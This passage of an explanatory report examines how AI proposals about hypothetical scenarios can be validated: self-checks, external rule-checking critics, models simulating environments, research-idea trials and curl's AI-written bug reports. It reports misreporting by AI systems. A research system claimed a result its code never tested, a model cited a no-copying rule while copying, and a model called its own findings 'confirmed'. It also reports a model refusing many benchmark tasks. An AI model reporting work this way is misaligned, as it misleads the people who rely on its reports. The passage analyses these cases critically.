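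The method can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, particularly with smaller models. In a problem about renovating a house, a model correctly rejected "1" as the profit. But it then took a 150% increase in value to mean that the house was now worth 150% of its price, and got the profit wrong.

Nobody seems to have tried this with speculative scenarios, but the method would be easy to adapt. Before asking for ideas about the keypad, a user could suggest entering all 10,000 codes in a row and ask which premises rule that out. The model would then write down the rule about three wrong codes before making its own proposal. This probably wouldn't reveal that the description leaves out what a restart does, because the model can reject the bad suggestion without considering a restart.

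### What a reader can confirm

Someone who only wants to know whether a proposal fits the scenario can judge the argument in the written check directly, if the check contains one. They don't need to know whether the check changed the model's answer, because that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

If a model writes "I have checked this plan against all four premises", the reader has no reasoning to judge. For the plan to enter all 10,000 codes in a row, the model could instead write "Three wrong codes lock the keypad, a locked keypad accepts no codes, and this plan enters a fourth before any restart." This check names a premise, states the background assumption and derives a conflict, and a reader can confirm each part without trusting the model.

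A check can name the right premise and still fail. In Kruthof's measles example, the checklist included the right constraint but with the wrong number, and o4-mini cited the rule against copying while it copied. Both checks were still specific enough that a reader who had the brief, or the list of test questions, could see they were wrong.

A claim that the plan doesn't conflict with the premises is harder to confirm, because the model may have overlooked a conflict. The claim is more informative if the model also describes a situation in which the premises hold and the plan works. For the waiting plan, the model would have to describe a game in which every restart clears the lock, and the reader could then see that the plan depends on this.

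## What has to be added before a check counts as validation?

A written check can be easy to follow and still be wrong about what would happen if someone tried the proposal. For the check to count as validation, the proposal must be able to fail it for reasons that the model doesn't control and that are relevant to whether the proposal would work. A coin toss is outside the model's control, but its result has no bearing on whether a door opens.

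This condition applies to every step between the proposal and the verdict. GPT-4's program for probing its own simulation didn't meet it, because no result could have counted against anything. Anthropic's internal research model did get accurate responses from the real internet, but it interpreted them itself. Specifying in advance which result would count as a failure leaves less freedom to interpret the results.

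### Handing the verdict to outside critics

In the LLM-Modulo design, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Position*, a language model suggests plans and other programs decide whether they are correct. Members of the same group ran the self-critique experiments with GPT-4. The design works as follows:

1. *Specification:* a user describes the problem, and the model helps to fill in missing details.
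2. *Proposal:* the model writes a plan.
3. *Translation:* the model rewrites the plan in whatever format each critic needs, such as a timeline.
4. *Criticism:* "hard" critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible at that point and whether the plan stays within its budget. "Soft" critics judge style and preferences, and these can be language models.
5. *Feedback:* a controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The prompt may state only that the plan failed, or it may list the faults or suggest a repair.
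6. *Revision:* the model writes another plan, and the cycle repeats until every hard critic accepts one or the rounds run out.

People approve the critics' rules and help specify each problem, but they don't take part in the cycle. Someone who keeps prompting a model until its answer looks right may be supplying the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues.

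The design guarantees that any plan it returns is correct according to the hard critics' rules. It doesn't guarantee a plan, because the model may never suggest a good one. With a plan-checking program called VAL as the critic, models solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when unrelated words replaced the familiar ones, even though the guarantee was the same in both cases.

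A test on travel planning also shows that success can be rare even with the guarantee. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best prompting methods had produced acceptable plans only 0.7% of the time. Adding critics raised the rate about sixfold, to only around 4%.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that language models can't plan by themselves. That claim rests on models from 2024 and earlier and may not hold for current ones. But the guarantee comes from the critics, so it doesn't depend on that claim.

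### What a rule-checking program could decide about the keypad

Suppose a programmer writes a hard critic for the keypad game. The program tracks the time, the number of wrong codes and whether the keypad is locked, and it goes through a plan one action at a time. It could settle several questions about the plan to try three codes after every restart, but not all of them.

| Question about the waiting plan | What can settle it |
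|---|---|
| Does it use a network? | The rule-checking program |
| Does it enter more than three wrong codes between restarts? | The rule-checking program |
| Does it include all 10,000 codes, and how long would that take? | The rule-checking program |
| Does a restart clear the lock and the count of wrong codes? | The game or its source code |
| Does the game behave as its description claims? | The game or its source code |

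The program can't get past the first restart without a rule for what a restart does, and the premises don't provide one. If the programmer decides that a restart clears everything, the plan will pass. That result is correct for the keypad in the program, but it depends on the same assumption the model made.

A more careful programmer could run the plan under each of the four kinds of restart in the table at the start of the report. This would expose the hidden assumption. However, the table leaves out a restart that clears the lock but not the count. After such a restart, the next wrong code would bring the count to four and lock the keypad again. The player would get only one code per restart after the first three, and the search could take 69 days.

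A short run on a copy of the game would catch this. The tester could set the code to 0007, the eighth code the plan tries if it starts from 0000. If a restart clears both the lock and the count but leaves the code unchanged, the door opens after two restarts, or about 20 minutes. Under any of the other four kinds of restart, it almost certainly stays shut. The run would show that the plan fails even if the tester hadn't thought of the fifth kind, whereas the rule-checking program can only cover the kinds someone has listed. But the run is evidence about the original game only if the copy behaves the same way.

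### When the formal rules don't match the premises

Turning a premise into a rule can also go wrong. "Three wrong codes lock the keypad" doesn't specify whether entering the same wrong code twice counts once or twice. A programmer might translate "there is no network" into a rule against any action called "connect", and the checking program would approve a plan to e-mail the guard. Running it again wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake every time.

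LLM-Modulo has some protection against this. Programs can check that a translated plan has the right form, and human experts approve the rules. But a correctly formed plan can still have the wrong meaning, and an expert can overlook a bad rule.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that models wrote working code for several of the travel critics. Such a critic is more independent than a model's verdict on its own plan, because once the code is fixed, the model can't adjust it to suit a particular plan. But if the model wrote a false belief into the code, the critic will approve any plan that relies on the same belief, so it is worth testing a critic on plans whose correct verdicts are already known. For example, a critic for the keypad game should reject the plan to enter all 10,000 codes in a row.

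### A model that plays the environment

Instead of building a game, a user could ask the model to act as the keypad and describe what happens after each action. If the model's waiting plan assumed that restarts clear locks, the model will probably describe an unlocked keypad after the first restart. The door opens in this simulation because the model made the same assumption twice. A different model might make a different assumption, but it would have no information about how the game behaves either.

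Models make mistakes as simulators even when the prompt includes the rules. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 2,954 single steps from text games. GPT-4 received the current state of every object and the player's action, and had to predict the next state. When the step changed the state, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time.

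The model did better on the direct effects of actions, such as a sink being on after someone turns it on, where it reached 77.1%. For changes that the environment then makes by itself, such as the running sink filling a cup, its best score was 49.7%, which fell to about 24% without the game's rules. The keypad's restart is also a change that the environment makes by itself, and the description doesn't include the rule for it.

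Errors also accumulate. Wang and colleagues calculate that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would be right after ten steps less than 1% of the time, since 0.599¹⁰ is about 0.006. This assumes that every step involves a change and that errors are independent, so a real session might go better, but the waiting plan needs thousands of rounds.

Researchers have since tested much newer models. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full state of an environment and the code for each action. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the history of a session and asked for the environment's next response.

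| Study | Models | Accuracy when nothing changes | Accuracy when something changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 | At most 73.9% | At most 59.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-5.4 | 99% to 100% | 10% to 23% |
| Saban and colleagues | 20, including GPT-6 Astra | 43.5% on average | 27% to 28% on average if only objects named in the action change; 5.1% if others change too |

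The rows can't show whether models have improved, because the tasks and scoring differ. The models in *EnvSimBench* answered without extended reasoning, and they had to predict some values, such as clock timestamps, that can't be predicted without running the code.

The scores behind the *GlobeBench* average also vary widely. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.6% overall, Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.4%. Claude refused 675 of the 1,632 tasks, which counted as failures, and passed about 45% of the tasks it answered. Most of the hardest tasks were long audits in which one wrong value meant failure. Saban and colleagues work for Patronus AI, which has its own simulator, though that simulator came 19th out of 20.

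A wrong simulation can be hard to notice. In *EnvSimBench*, for four of the models, the predicted user message was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases where the model got an update of three or more values wrong. In the keypad game, a similar error would be to display "wrong code" correctly without adding one to the count. The user would see nothing unusual until the keypad failed to lock.

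*GlobeBench* has a similar case, in which a player tried to craft an item after using up a quota. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the crafting would succeed, but the real game blocked it because of a limit set eleven turns earlier. The prediction looked plausible from the last action alone.

Stating the rules clearly helps. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) found that large models could handle the rules of a simple grid world when the prompt specified them clearly, but had more trouble when they had to infer the rules from a minimal description. Speculative scenarios are usually closer to the minimal description.

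Training on the environment helps even more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained small models on tens of thousands of recorded sessions. The trained models correctly predicted about 99% of the next states in a household game and a science game. The best untrained model, which saw three examples in its prompt, got 77% and 73% right. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, calls the advantage of trained models one of the field's most consistent findings.

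Li and colleagues then repeated actions from the simulated sessions in the real environments. In a text game called TextWorld, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside one of the simulators, but the same actions completed only 69% of the tasks in the real game. GPT-5's actions completed every task in both. These replays count as validation because they could show that the simulator was wrong.

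A simulator that has passed many such replays provides evidence about its environment. But its training and the replays both required the real environment, which a speculative scenario usually doesn't have.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Research ideas are speculative proposals that people can test. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea for a study of language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could change experimental details but not the core method. Experts scored the ideas out of 10 beforehand and the finished projects out of 10 afterwards, both times without knowing whether a person or the system had produced the idea.

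| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Harsher reviewing of finished projects should have lowered both by similar amounts. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower than the human ones, but that difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't show that they were worse.

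Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One thought an idea was worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method had improved results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Six AI ideas had proposed recruiting people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

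The early reviewers were independent of the model and could have rejected its ideas. But they judged how promising an idea looked, not how well the method performed, and in most cases their scores correlated only weakly with the later ones. An outside opinion therefore can't replace trying the idea. The study covered only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the drop could be different for other topics or newer models.

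*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also does the experiments. It too ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An expert chose 50 of its roughly 2,000 ideas, and the system tried five times to write and run an experiment for each. Of these 250 attempts, 41% finished successfully. The system flagged 19 ideas with interesting results, and 13 of these satisfied at least two of three outside reviewers, who read the papers that the system had written. One of the researchers then read the code and repeated the experiments with more data, and six ideas passed this check.

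Three of the seven late rejections were of effects that disappeared with more data. In another, the system reported that an agent did better when it built a map of facts about its surroundings and verified the map before using it. The code did build the map, but both that agent and the one it was compared with chose their actions at random and never used it.

The computer ran that experiment, and the model couldn't control the numbers that came out. But the model wrote both the code that determined what the numbers measured and the report that interpreted them. The outside reviewers approved the result because they saw only the report. Running an experiment is not enough for validation if the model also decides what to run and nobody checks that it matches the proposal.

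In one of the six surviving results, a language model predicted the next state of a text game, and its stated confidence correlated only weakly with its accuracy. When a user asks a model to simulate an environment, its stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that its predictions are correct.

### Security reports that a maintainer can confirm

Software maintainers have a similar problem when someone reports a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The report may be convincing even if the flaw doesn't exist. It can be checked by *reproduction*, in which someone other than the reporter follows the report on the actual software to see whether the described failure occurs.

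In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the data transfer tool curl, ended its programme of paying for such reports. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, the project had received 20 submissions since the start of the year. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. In a post that LWN's *Stenberg* quotes, he complained about the time spent debunking bad reports and about people who twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability.

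He had already tried to discourage AI-written reports by asking people to declare whether they had used AI. LWN reports that this worked for three or four submissions before people stopped admitting they had. The declaration was weak for the same reason as a model's assurance about its own proposal, since in both cases the one being checked controls the answer.

The reports later became much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a later post by Stenberg, puts the share that turned out to be vulnerabilities at about 15% to 16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance. AI assistance alone therefore can't explain the bad reports in January. The project had changed how it handled reports, and models had presumably improved too, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. These figures also don't compare reports with and without a successful reproduction.

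Even with the better reports, about five in six were not confirmed vulnerabilities. Some of those were probably real bugs that didn't affect security, as in January. Reproducing a failure shows that the software misbehaves, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. Someone still has to judge that, and maintainers can disagree with reporters about what counts as a vulnerability.

In May 2026, Stenberg received a report on curl from one of Anthropic's models. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes him as saying that the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", and that he found the word "confirmed" a little amusing when the AI had done the confirming. A model with the right tools could run the software and record a failure, which a maintainer could then try to reproduce. But a model can also write "confirmed" after only reading the code, so the maintainer needs to know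 what was run and what happened.

### Scenarios that no test can reach

Nobody can visit Klapaucius's universe to see whether overloading it would reveal anything, or rerun the last twenty years without smartphones. For scenarios like these, anyone checking a proposal can show only that it is consistent with the premises and the background facts, unless those guarantee the goal.

Someone could program a small universe for Klapaucius and run his plan there. They would first have to decide whether its inhabitants can notice a delay, which the scenario leaves open. If they decide that the inhabitants can, a success would show only that the plan works in one universe that fits the description, not that it would work in the original scenario.

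If the plan works in a program that satisfies every premise, the plan is consistent with those premises. An outside test can therefore support a claim of consistency even when it can't show that the plan would succeed. The program might crash or break a premise, however confident the model is. A failed attempt proves less, because the plan might work in another program that fits the same premises.

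If the plan works in one such program and fails in another, asking the model again won't settle the matter. If the scenario is fictional, its writer can settle it by adding a premise, as Conan Doyle could have done with a sequel. Nobody has that authority over a question about what would have happened in real history. Historians can look for evidence about parts of the answer, such as what people used before they had smartphones, but they can't observe the outcome.
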